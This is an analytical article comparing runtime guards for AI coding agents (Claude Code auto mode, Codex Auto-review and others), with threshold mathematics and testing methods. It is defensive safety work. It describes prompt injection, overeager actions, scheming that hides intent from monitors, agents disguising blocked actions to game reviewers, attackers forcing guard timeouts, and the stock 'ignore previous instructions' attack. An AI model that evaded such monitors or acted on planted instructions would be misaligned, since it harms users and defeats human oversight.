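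Like auto mode, OpenAI's reviewer may approve a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. A person approving requests by hand would have faced 720 interruptions instead of three.

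The researchers measured misses mostly on synthetic cases because the company's traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, including unintended data transfers and operations that can't be undone. It denied 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories: running an attacker's code, revealing secrets and uploading data. When they added categories such as deletion and tampering with data, the figure fell to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say that the reviewer let most of the additional cases through because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed. On the hard version of the MonitoringBench test, the reviewer objected to at least one action in 96.1% of trajectories.

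They also say that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. They recommend other forms of monitoring for that, including reading the model's private reasoning. Anthropic claims only that its own judge can still block a model that conceals its intentions if the action itself breaks a rule. This gives no protection when the action looks harmless.

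### Why the two sets of figures can't be compared

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions judged | Most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder | Requests to leave the sandbox and calls to tools that need approval |
| What the judge reads | User messages, tool calls, standing instructions | User messages, the agent's visible messages, tool calls and their results |
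| Procedure | Yes or no, then reasoning if flagged | One review with a written reason |
| Actions blocked in ordinary use | 0.4% of tool calls | 0.9% of reviewed requests |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

These figures don't establish that OpenAI's reviewer blocks more harmless actions or misses fewer dangerous ones than Anthropic's. The 0.9% is a share of requests to cross the sandbox's boundary, which are riskier on average than the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. The reviewer blocked 0.07% of all actions. OpenAI also measured approval on requests that users had approved. Users approve almost everything, including some dangerous commands, so a few of the denials may have been correct.

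The dangerous cases differ even more, because Anthropic's 52 are real events while OpenAI's are synthetic, and synthetic cases can be easier to recognise. Anthropic's judge missed 5.7% of its own synthetic data leaks, a third of its miss rate on the real overeager actions, though the two sets also involve different kinds of harm. OpenAI's recall also covers only requests that reach the reviewer. If an agent deletes the wrong files inside the sandbox, that action never goes to the reviewer, so it doesn't count as a miss.

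*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) left Codex out of its comparison because most of the harms in its tests would never have gone to review in Codex's default sandbox. A fair comparison would have required changing the sandbox's policy.

Claude Code's sandbox leaves the reviewer far fewer actions to check, but it offers little protection to the files inside it. Auto mode's judge covers more actions, so it has more chances both to catch mistakes and to make them. Users can run the two together, which reduces the dependence on either.

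### Three other judges

LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source toolkit, includes an alignment check whose judge, unlike Anthropic's, reads the agent's reasoning. It looks for signs that the agent has drifted from the user's goal, for instance because a web page has given it a new one. This can reveal an attack before the agent does anything harmful, but it also exposes the judge to text that the attacker may have influenced, and a plausible explanation could mislead it.

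Google added the User Alignment Critic to the agent in its Chrome browser. After the agent plans a step, the critic decides whether that step serves the user's stated goal and can veto it. The critic receives only a description of the proposed action, not the web page's content, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. It could presumably identify a bank transfer as unrelated to a request to compare hotel prices, but it can't use details on the page to decide whether a hotel booking is the right one.

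OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is an open model trained to classify text according to whatever policy the developer supplies. As with auto mode, developers can change the policy without retraining the model, but they can also run gpt-oss-safeguard on their own machines. Wu and colleagues gave its 20-billion-parameter version the user's request, the proposed command and a policy. They compared it with Qwen3Guard, whose categories of harm are fixed, and with auto mode.

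The researchers used two benchmarks. SABER contains 682 tasks in which carrying out a legitimate request carelessly causes harm. YoloFS-Ext, which they built, has 102 dangerous tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each has a safe version with the same request and command but harmless code in the tool.

| Judge | Tasks ending in harm, SABER | Tasks ending in harm, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
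|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper, in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing on YoloFS-Ext, yet harm was four points lower than with no judge, which can only be chance variation in what the agent did. The results for gpt-oss-safeguard therefore show at most a modest benefit from supplying a policy. For the auto mode row, the researchers ran the rules from Anthropic's auto mode on an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, with a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, as the agent, so the row doesn't measure Anthropic's product.

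The large difference is between Caper, the researchers' own system, and the rest. Caper runs each command in a copy of the workspace before judging it. For example, the command "make clean" normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes, so in some workspaces it could delete all the source code. A judge that reads only the command can't distinguish these cases. Caper records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted, and summarizes this for the judge. If the judge blocks the command, Caper restores the workspace.

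Without a report of each action's observed effects, the same judge could reduce harm only by blocking many safe tasks too. It blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks matched to the dangerous ones, and 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm. When it had to predict the effects from the command and the files involved, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the safe tasks. When it received the effects observed in the researchers' own test software, harm was 7.8% and it blocked 1.0% of the safe tasks. Better rules wouldn't have produced the same improvement, because the judge lacked the facts to apply them without the report.

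Running commands first has limits. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the workspace, so it has to cut off the network during the trial. It couldn't be used to check a refund, because the trial would send the money. A malicious tool could also detect the trial and avoid doing harm until it ended, and neither benchmark includes such an attack.

### Rules in the prompt or rules in the weights

A judge that reads its rules at run time is much easier to change than a classifier trained on them. Anthropic had to retrain its biology classifier to narrow what it blocked, whereas a user of auto mode can change the rules by adding a sentence to a settings file. If the online shop extended its returns period over Christmas, it could update the judge's rules the same afternoon.

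Because the rules are easy to change, users can also make mistakes easily. In auto mode, a user who writes a new list of hard rules and leaves out the marker for the defaults deletes the built-in ban on leaking data. A developer can add an exception that overrides one of the organisation's soft rules. A new sentence may also have effects that nobody has tested. Anthropic offers a command that has a model point out any of a user's rules that are ambiguous or likely to block harmless actions. This brings back the critique step of Constitutional AI and applies it to the rules themselves, but it can't replace a test on real actions.

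Run-time rules take more compute per check. The judge has to process the rules and part of the conversation every time, while the agent waits. Auto mode limits the compute and delay by letting most actions skip the judge and asking for reasoning only on the few it flags. Anthropic's classifiers for weapons information check every exchange with about 1% extra compute, which no long prompt could match. Training can also improve accuracy, and Sharma and colleagues' classifiers outperformed a larger Claude model with a prompt. For a narrow subject with stable rules and heavy traffic, training is probably worth the effort.

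The main objection to prompted judges is that they are inconsistent. When auto mode appeared, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they aren't deterministic. He prefers a sandbox that sets fixed limits on file access and network connections. Trębacz and colleagues accept that such protections offer no guarantees, and their own testers misled the reviewer into approving some commands. A trained classifier that outputs a score avoids random variation, but it can still make the same mistake repeatedly.

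Willison's other example is an attack that the judge would allow even if it applied its rules correctly every time. Auto mode's exceptions let the agent install the packages that a project lists. On the day he wrote, attackers had compromised one such package, LiteLLM, and a project that didn't specify an exact version could have installed the compromised one.

A prompted judge can explain its verdict, whereas a classifier like Anthropic's returns only a score. The explanation helps the agent recover from a denial. Codex finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of its denied actions, according to Trębacz and colleagues. The explanation also helps a developer find the rule that caused a false alarm, although a model's stated reason isn't always what produced its decision. In most auto mode sessions, however, the agent now receives only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data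 Exfiltration", and the user has to look up what the rule forbids.

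## Setting thresholds and deciding what a flag does

Whether a guard is a trained classifier or a model prompted with rules, its developer has to decide how suspicious an action must be before the guard stops it. That depends on how much harm false alarms and missed detections do, and the harm from a false alarm depends on what happens after a flag. A false alarm that ends a three-hour session is far worse than one that makes the agent try another command.

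### When to block

Suppose a guard gives an action probability p of being harmful. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Blocking is a mistake only if the action is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing is a mistake only if the action is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when:

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to:

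p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the online shop loses $5 in staff time when it holds up a proper refund and $90 when it pays a wrong one, it should block any refund with more than a 5.3% chance of being wrong. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%. These costs differ between actions, so one threshold for all of an agent's tools rarely makes sense.

If a guard's prompt states how harmful each kind of error is and leaves the decision to the model, the stated harms can change the model's estimate of the risk, which should depend only on the evidence. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this with four models that reviewed software patches, half of which were known to fail their tests. Each model estimated the chance that a patch would fail, then accepted or rejected it. The matched prompts differed only in the stated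 harm of accepting a bad patch and the threshold that follows from it. When that harm rose from 1 to 10 times that of rejecting a good patch, the estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average, and not all in the same direction.

Some of that movement was ordinary variation between runs, and for one of the four models the researchers couldn't distinguish the movement from that variation. But one model, Mistral, often repeated the threshold printed in its prompt as its own estimate. The models' decisions were also worse than rejecting every patch, which would have cost 1 unit per pair of patches, while their decisions cost between 1.4 and 3.7. When Kudum and colleagues applied the 10-to-1 threshold in code to the estimates from the equal-cost prompts, the cost fell to between 1.0 and 1.1.

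Developers should therefore have the guard output only a probability, and weigh misses against false alarms in code. This still didn't make the reviewers useful when a miss counted as 10 times worse than a false alarm. At that ratio, the rule accepts a patch only if its estimated probability of being bad is below 9.1%. The models' estimates were rarely that low, so the rule accepted at most 2.25% of patches. When misses are much worse than false alarms and the guard can't tell good from bad very well, the formula blocks nearly everything.

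The probability must also reflect how common dangerous actions are where the guard is deployed. Suppose half the actions in a guard's training data were dangerous, and the guard correctly gives a certain kind of action in that data a 90% chance of harm, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one in 1,000 actions in deployment is dangerous, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, or a probability of about 0.9%. With a 1% threshold, the guard should let the action through.

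### Error rates when danger is rare

Anthropic's published error rates for auto mode show how much this matters. Assume 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The last column of the table counts a false alarm as 1 and a miss as 99.

| | Dangerous actions caught | False alarms | Flags that are correct | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 0 | 0 | – | 990 |
| First stage alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1.1% | 914 |
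| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% | 208 |

The first stage alone misses the fewest dangerous actions but is barely better than having no guard. An action it flags has a 1.1% chance of being dangerous, just above the threshold, so blocking is right on that evidence. The second stage then confirms some of the flagged actions, which have a 17% chance of being dangerous, and clears the rest, which have only about a 0.13% chance. Blocking the cleared actions too would stop one more dangerous action but cause 809 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about 780 times as bad as a false alarm.

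These figures are based on an assumed 10 dangerous actions, but nobody knows the number in real traffic. If there were 100, about two-thirds of the full pipeline's flags would be correct.

Small error rates also add up over a long session. If the guard judges 200 harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is:

1 − (1 − 0.004)^200 = 0.55

So a user would see at least one false block in 55% of such sessions. The first stage alone would produce about 17 false blocks per session.

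Anthropic reports a far lower share for the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of auto mode sessions included a denial, justified or not. The sessions may have been short, since 26 judged actions per session would be enough to produce that figure. False blocks also probably cluster, because an agent blocked once for a missing permission is likely to be blocked for it again, which leaves more sessions with no false blocks.

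### Combining two checks

With two checks, a developer can block when either one flags an action or only when both do. If either can block, a dangerous action has to get past both, so misses fall, but each check adds its own false alarms. If both must agree, one mistaken flag does no harm, but one miss is enough to let a dangerous action through. For two checks that each have a 2% false positive rate and a 10% miss rate, with independent errors:

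| Rule | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 2% | 10% |
| Either can block | 3.96% | 1% |
| Both must agree | 0.04% | 19% |

Auto mode and Anthropic's 2026 cascade each use two checks, and both must agree before the system blocks. Yang's system combines coded rules with a language model, and either one can block on its own.

The 1% miss rate is the attractive number in the table, and it is usually too optimistic, because two checks that read the same text or run on similar models tend to miss the same things. Suppose 5% of dangerous actions are invisible to both, perhaps because the harm depends on a file that neither reads. To reach a 10% miss rate, each check then misses about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. The share that gets past both is:

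5% + 95% × 5.3% × 5.3% = 5.3%

That is more than five times the combined miss rate of independent checks. A third or fourth check with the same blind spot could not bring the rate below 5%. If the two checks miss exactly the same 10%, the second adds only false alarms.

In an experiment by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers did a coding task, and partway through, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, and auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053. Of the 116 that auto mode missed, the testers blocked 6, compared with about 16 expected from their overall rate. Blocking a command if either the tester or auto mode rejected it would have stopped 943, hardly more than auto mode alone, and requiring both to reject it would have stopped 137. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than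 real users do.

Checks overlap less when they read different inputs. Anthropic argues that an attacker's text has to get past two checks to defeat auto mode. It must first get past the scan of tool results, then lead the agent to an action that looks authorised to a judge that never reads the text. An overeager agent only has to get past the judge.

### Blocking with a reason

After a flag, the system can block the action, ask a person, pass the work to another model, or end the session. If it blocks the action, it can also return a reason so that the agent can revise its plan.

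A plain block is the simplest to build, but the agent learns only that something failed. Codex also returns the reviewer's reason and instructions. According to OpenAI, the agent must not use a workaround to get the same outcome. It may continue only if it finds a materially safer way; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. Claude Code gives its agent similar instructions. Anthropic says this makes false alarms tolerable, because each one leads to a single retry instead of ending the session.

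A stricter guard is also justified when false alarms do less harm. If a miss does 99 units of harm and the harm from a false alarm falls from 1 unit to 0.1, the threshold drops from 1% to about 0.1%.

The reason also reveals what triggered the guard, so the agent could learn to disguise the same action. Trębacz and colleagues say OpenAI monitors for attempts to game its reviewer.

Evidence that feedback helps is mixed. Hints recovered about half of the task success lost to LeanGuard's plain refusals. In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) tested their own organisation's guard. They ran four models through 400 tool-call scenarios in areas such as payments, health records and system administration, giving 1,600 runs in each of four set-ups.

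| Set-up | Unsafe calls carried out | p-value against no guard |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 10.6% | – |
| Check on the agent's text | 8.1% | 0.060 |
| Check on the tool call | 7.7% | 0.027 |
| Check on the tool call, then revision | 7.1% | 0.007 |

The experiment supports the conclusion that the guard helped somewhat, though even the best set-up let through about two-thirds of the unsafe calls. It doesn't support ranking the set-ups in the table, because the gap between checking text and checking tool calls could easily be due to chance (p = 0.744), and so could the gain from revision (p = 0.614). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the guard had no effect.

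The paper reports that these rates are based on 1,600 runs, but the per-model percentages and p-values fit 1,000 runs much better. The 10.6% therefore probably excludes scenarios where no unsafe action was possible.

The best place for the check also varied by model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out unsafe calls in 2.4% of runs with the text check and 6.8% with the tool-call check. Verma and colleagues explain that when this model refuses in words, it usually doesn't make the call either. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with the tool-call check.

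In the revision set-up, the guard sent 31 blocked calls back to the agents, and no agent replaced one with a different unsafe call. With only 31 attempts, the true rate of unsafe replacements could still be as high as about 9%. Task completion barely changed in any set-up.

A second experiment compared retries with and without feedback, using written answers instead of tool calls. All 426 answers had scored below the guard's pass mark. After up to three retries, 49.1% passed without feedback, and 60.3% passed when the model was told what was wrong. When a separate model rewrote the answers, 96.9% passed, but another model's rating of their usefulness fell from 4.70 to 3.65 out of 5. The same scoring system supplied the feedback and decided what passed, so some of the improvement may come from tailoring answers to that system.

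### A guard trained to ask for revisions

Revision suits prompt injections because the agent's task is legitimate and only the planted instructions are harmful. In the shop example, the guard should block the planted headphones refund and allow the kettle refund. A guard that can only flag the whole plan as unsafe may lead the agent to abandon both refunds.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard trained to choose between three verdicts. "Proceed" lets the action run, "refuse" ends the task, and "update" sends the agent written feedback so it can drop the harmful part and plan again. The guard then checks the new plan, and the agent gets at most three attempts.

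For training data, the researchers had agents carry out tasks and labelled each trajectory by what the agent did. The right verdict was "update" if the agent had followed planted instructions and "refuse" if it had carried out a harmful request from the user. GPT-5.4 wrote the feedback for each case, covering what the user wanted, what the agent was about to do and whether the two matched. The researchers threw out any feedback that ended in the wrong verdict and trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the rest.

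They tested it on Agent Security Bench, pairing 51 harmless tasks with 40 attacker instructions. The attack appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result. These are averages over both positions and four agents:

| Guard | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| Same model before training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
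| Trained guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The untrained model worked in the same feedback loop and could give the same three verdicts. It stopped more attacks than the trained guard, but mostly by making agents refuse, and the agents completed slightly fewer tasks than with no guard. The guard therefore needed both the option to revise and training in when to use it.

Per 100 attacked tasks, the trained guard lets through about 5 more attacks than the other guard but causes about 42 fewer abandoned tasks, so it is the better choice unless a successful attack does more than about 8.5 times as much harm as an abandoned task. An attack that leaks a company's passwords probably does that much harm. But most tasks in ordinary use contain no attack, and of the 51 tasks without one, agents with the trained guard completed nearly as many as unguarded agents did.

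One revision was usually enough. Of 1,885 "update" verdicts, 93.4% led to a final decision at the next check, and 2.5% reached the limit on attempts.

Much of the average improvement came from agents that were easy to hijack. GPT-5.1 was already fairly resistant to attacks in tool results. With the guard, the success rate of those attacks fell from 27.4% to 11.4%, but task completion rose only from 70.4% to 72.8%. The attacks were also crude, since they all used an explicit command to ignore previous instructions. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of attack might get past the guard and that every check and revision makes the agent slower.

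### Asking a person

A person may know things the guard doesn't, such as whose branch the agent is about to delete. But asking is worth the interruption only if the person actually looks. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 99 and an interruption costs 0.2. For an action with a 1% chance of harm, allowing and blocking both have an expected cost of 0.99. Asking someone who always judges correctly costs only 0.2. If the person catches just 13.6% of dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did, asking costs:

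0.2 + 0.01 × 0.864 × 99 = 1.06

This is worse than either allowing or blocking without asking.

Attention also declines during a session. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In everyday use, Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans it presents for approval. This is surely partly because plans give people more to disagree with, but the difference still suggests asking for approval only on larger decisions.

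If people have to approve only the actions a guard flags, they see fewer prompts. In the example with 10,000 actions, a person would see about 48 prompts, and one in six would concern a dangerous action. People would presumably take more care than if they had to approve every action, when only one prompt in 1,000 would matter. The testers' results don't measure this, because their dangerous prompt came among routine ones.

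Users also need a way to overrule the guard. In OpenAI's Codex, a user can pick a denied action and approve it for one retry. The approval covers only that exact action. The reviewer receives the approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Passing the request to another model

When a biology question to Claude Fable 5 is blocked, Claude Opus 5, a weaker model, answers it instead. Anthropic calls this a fallback and says Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much.

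The classifiers run on every request to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and users can see when a fallback happens. Besides biology, Anthropic's support page lists offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits or malware, as a trigger. Anthropic tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity and advises against using these models for professional biology research.

A false alarm does less harm when it triggers a fallback instead of a refusal, and misuse in biology could be catastrophic, so both halves of the formula lead to a very low threshold. That threshold serves professional biologists poorly, because they need exactly the ability that the fallback takes away.

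Falling back to a weaker model works when the danger comes from the stronger model's knowledge. It would do little about most of the dangerous actions that agents take, because a weaker model can delete a branch or pay a wrong refund just as easily.

### Stopping after repeated denials

An agent that keeps proposing blocked actions gets more chances to find one that the guard misses. Codex therefore ends the agent's current turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews. Claude Code pauses auto mode after three denials in a row or 20 in total, and asks the user to approve actions by hand.

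If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of raising a false alarm, three given harmless actions in a row would all raise one about once in 16 million times. Three denials in a row therefore almost always have a common cause. An attacker may have hijacked the agent, or the guard may lack some fact about the company's systems and repeat the same mistake. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the guard is missing context.

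This matters most when nobody is there to ask. In March 2026, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached the limit. Later versions block the action but let the agent keep working. This lets more unattended jobs finish, but it also lets a hijacked agent keep trying.

### When the guard doesn't answer

A guard that runs as a separate model can time out, go offline or return something the software can't read. The developer has to decide in advance whether the system should then allow the agent's action without review (failing open) or stop it (failing closed).

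Without a verdict, the best estimate of p is the base rate. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the action should be allowed under the threshold formula. Stopping every unreviewed action is right only if a miss is more than 999 times as bad. But the base rate is a poor guide if an attacker can cause the failure, for instance with an input so long that the guard times out, because the unreviewed action would then be the attacker's. The base rate also averages over actions with very different risks, from web searches, which carry little risk, to deletions, which could be permanent.

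Coding agents mostly fail closed. Claude Code denies an action when the server returns no verdict on it, and Anthropic says Claude Code can stop the turn after ten consecutive responses without a verdict. File reads and most edits inside the project folder continue during an outage because they don't need a verdict. *Auto Mode*, the documentation for a similar feature in the coding agent Qwen Code, says the feature also blocks an action if the classifier is unreachable, times out or returns an unreadable answer.

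The agent should also be told that it hit a failure, not a refusal, or it may abandon a good plan. Codex reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe.

Claude Code makes an exception for subagents. If the guard is unavailable when a subagent finishes, the main agent still receives its report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

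## Testing a guardrail

To set a threshold, a developer needs to know the guard's false positive rate and miss rate. One test rarely measures both well, because harmless actions are plentiful and dangerous ones are rare. Developers can start with public benchmarks, then replay recorded traffic, invent dangerous actions, invite outsiders to attack the guard, run it in production without letting it block anything, and keep monitoring it after release. The early tests take little work to run and repeat, while the later ones are closer to real use but make it harder to tell which verdicts were right.

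### Public benchmarks

AgentDojo gives an agent everyday tasks with simulated tools, such as handling email or paying bills, and plants an attacker's instructions in the tools' output. Zheng and colleagues scored guards on it by running the same agent with each guard. They measured the attack success rate and the share of harmless tasks the agent still completed. Both figures depend on the agent as well as the guard.

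In the AgentHarm benchmark, the user is the attacker. It scores how far the agent gets with harmful tasks and how many harmless ones it completes. Neither AgentHarm nor the previous benchmark tests for overeager actions, where the agent does more than a well-meaning user asked for, because in both the danger comes from someone with bad intentions.

ATBench gives a guard the whole trajectory of a finished session to label safe or unsafe. *AgentDoG* (2026) used a first release of 500 trajectories. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) expanded the set to 1,000, of which 497 are unsafe. The sessions average nine turns and together use 1,954 different tools. Software generated each session from a plan that specified where the risk enters, what the agent does wrong and what harm follows. Some plans introduce a risk early that only takes effect several turns later. A session in which the agent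 notices an injection and ignores it counts as safe, so a guard can't score well by flagging every suspicious web page.

The table shows results for AgentDoG and for two general models that the researchers prompted to act as judges. The false positive rates are derived from the published precision and recall.

| Judge | F1 | Miss rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.7 | 13% | 40% |
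| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.9 | 29% | 18% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 71.1 | 11% | 61% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but it wrongly flagged more than twice as many safe sessions as Gemini 3 Flash did. Accuracy can be even more misleading. Qwen3Guard had 51.5% accuracy while catching only 0.4% of unsafe sessions, because half the sessions were safe and it labeled nearly all sessions safe.

A guard that scores well on finished trajectories may still be poor at judging an action before it runs. Zheng and colleagues compared AgentDoG with the general model it was trained from. Training raised the average F1 on three trajectory benchmarks from 63.3 to 77.8, but it lowered the score on single tool calls, which a runtime guardrail has to judge, from 69.2 to 61.1.

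Scores also depend heavily on the benchmark and on how researchers run it. AgentDoG's accuracy was 91.8% on R-Judge, an older trajectory benchmark, but 64.0% on ATBench. Li and colleagues report 73.7% accuracy for GPT-5.4 on ATBench, while Zheng and colleagues report 65.9%, perhaps because they used different prompts or versions of the benchmark. Comparisons between guards are therefore safest within a single experiment.

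Li and colleagues warn that their synthetic sessions may not resemble those of deployed agents. The even split between safe and unsafe sessions inflates precision and F1, because real traffic is far less balanced.

### Prompts that aren't in public sets

Guard models may do well on public benchmarks because their training data included the same prompts or very similar ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was only 33.8% on the new ones.

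Those two figures aren't quite comparable, because 135 of the 145 new prompts were harmful, while the public set included about 500 harmless ones. A guard that rarely flags anything would lose accuracy on the new set even if it recognised harmful prompts equally well in both. Young reports a 26-point drop for Llama Guard 3, but his totals imply that it caught about a fifth of harmful prompts in each set. Qwen3Guard did get worse at recognising harmful prompts, catching about 90% of them in the public set but only about a third in the new one.

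It is less clear why the guards did worse on the new prompts. These prompts have professional pretexts that hide their purpose, and some might be honest questions. In one, a supposed vendor asks how to access the company's vendor database. The new prompts may have been harder for the guards, whether or not the guards had memorised the public ones. Young says his results can't prove memorisation. He also wrote the new prompts himself, so they may include too many attacks he expected to work.

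*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a prompt injection detector scored a perfect F1 on a test set that overlapped with public data and zero on 200 examples from another benchmark. This is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the second set may contain harmful requests with no injection to detect.

Guards can generalise to some extent to sources of risk they weren't trained on. Zheng and colleagues trained a version of StepGuard on only two of ATBench's eight sources of risk. It was right 74.9% of the time on the other six, nearly as often as a version trained on all eight (76.8%). However, the training and test sessions came from closely related generators, so this doesn't show how StepGuard would handle cases that somebody else wrote. A developer should keep a private test set and remove from it any case that has influenced the guard's training or prompt.

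### Replaying real traffic

In a replay, the developer runs the guard on recorded tool calls and counts how many it would block. This is the best early measure of false alarms, because the calls come from real work and the developer can repeat the test after every change. Auto mode's 0.4% false positive rate comes from a replay of 10,000 calls by Anthropic employees, so the true rate for such traffic is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%. Other companies' agents do different work, so their rates may differ a lot.

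A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a block, because the recording continues as if the call had gone through. It also reveals little about the dangerous calls the guardrail misses, because dangerous calls are rare. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, someone would have to label 100,000 calls to find 100 dangerous ones. This is why Anthropic had only 52 real overeager actions to test on.

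Auto mode missed about 9 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for its true miss rate comes from the Wilson formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed miss rate (9/52, or 0.173), n is the number of cases (52) and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is 0.196 ± 0.102, or roughly 9% to 30%. A guardrail with a true miss rate of 9% would typically miss about 5 of 52 cases, and one with a rate of 30% would miss about 15, so 9 misses could occur by chance at either rate. Narrowing the interval to about ±5 percentage points would take about 220 cases.

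A perfect score on a small set is also weak evidence. If the guard had missed none of the 52 cases, its true miss rate could still have been almost 6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. These calculations assume that the cases are independent. Running one scenario ten times adds much less information than running ten different scenarios, so Trajectory Labs' 720 attempts, which came from 72 scenarios, provide less evidence than 720 independent cases would.

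### Inventing dangerous actions

Developers can generate as many dangerous actions as they like. The 1,000 synthetic data leaks that Anthropic created included uploads of sensitive files, code sent to untrusted servers and passwords hidden in web addresses. Auto mode's 5.7% miss rate on them has a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 7%. This is much narrower than the interval for the 52 real cases, but it only covers sampling error and doesn't account for kinds of leaks that nobody thought to generate.

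The choice of cases can affect a measured miss rate far more than sampling error does. Auto mode's miss rate on the vague requests of Ji and colleagues was 81.0%, with an interval of 73.8% to 87.4%. On tasks that involved cleaning up leftover files and records, it was 92.9%. These figures are all far above the 9% to 30% range for the real overeager actions, so sampling error can't explain the difference. A developer should report misses separately for each kind of case, because a single average depends mostly on how many of each kind the test contains.

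Dangerous test cases are most useful alongside harmless ones that look almost the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) describes a test with 40 scenarios, each in four versions that differ in what the user has authorised. A guard that reacts only to the operation can't get all four right if the correct verdicts differ. The online shop could test the headphones refund in four versions: the customer asks for it, the customer asks only for the kettle, the customer asks the shop to wait, and the only request is in the white text.

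A test also needs a rule for when the guard gives no usable verdict. One guard in *Same Operation, Different Permission* returned an invalid answer on 67 of 160 inputs, and the paper kept these in the total. Excluding them would have made the guard look better than it was.

### Comparing the guard with people

Auto mode replaces a person's approval, so a developer also needs to know how many dangerous commands people would stop. In one experiment, Anthropic planted one dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions. A research vendor recruited the testers, who worked in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. If a tester approved the planted command, nothing dangerous ran.

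The testers stopped 143 of the commands and auto mode stopped 937, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's stayed the same. Fatigue is a likely reason, but people who approve everything quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. Placing the planted command at a random position would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it did this.

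The setting was artificial, since the testers had nothing of their own to lose. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the results could reflect either a few careful people or many who were occasionally attentive. The commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier to judge than an overeager action that looks like part of the task. The study didn't measure false alarms, so a tester who refused every prompt would have got a perfect score.

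Anthropic was testing its own product and chose which results to publish, but the gap is large enough that auto mode would probably still do better than people who approve routine prompts under similar conditions. The study doesn't show that auto mode would do better than a careful expert reviewing one important change. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand.

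### Letting outsiders attack

Outside attackers can find weaknesses that a guard's developers didn't think to test for, as they did in the bounty programs for Constitutional Classifiers. In a two-week pilot described in *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. It also used existing tests, such as MonitoringBench, and attacks that unfolded during a live session.

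Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations, and Anthropic changed auto mode, mainly by giving the judge more facts about the code repository. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Auto mode now caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of the unseen attacks it had previously caught. Across the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

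The unseen attacks matter most, because a developer can fix the shared ones individually without improving anything else. Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for them. If that rate also started at 12%, it would now be:

0.5 × 12% + 0.02 × 88% = 7.8%

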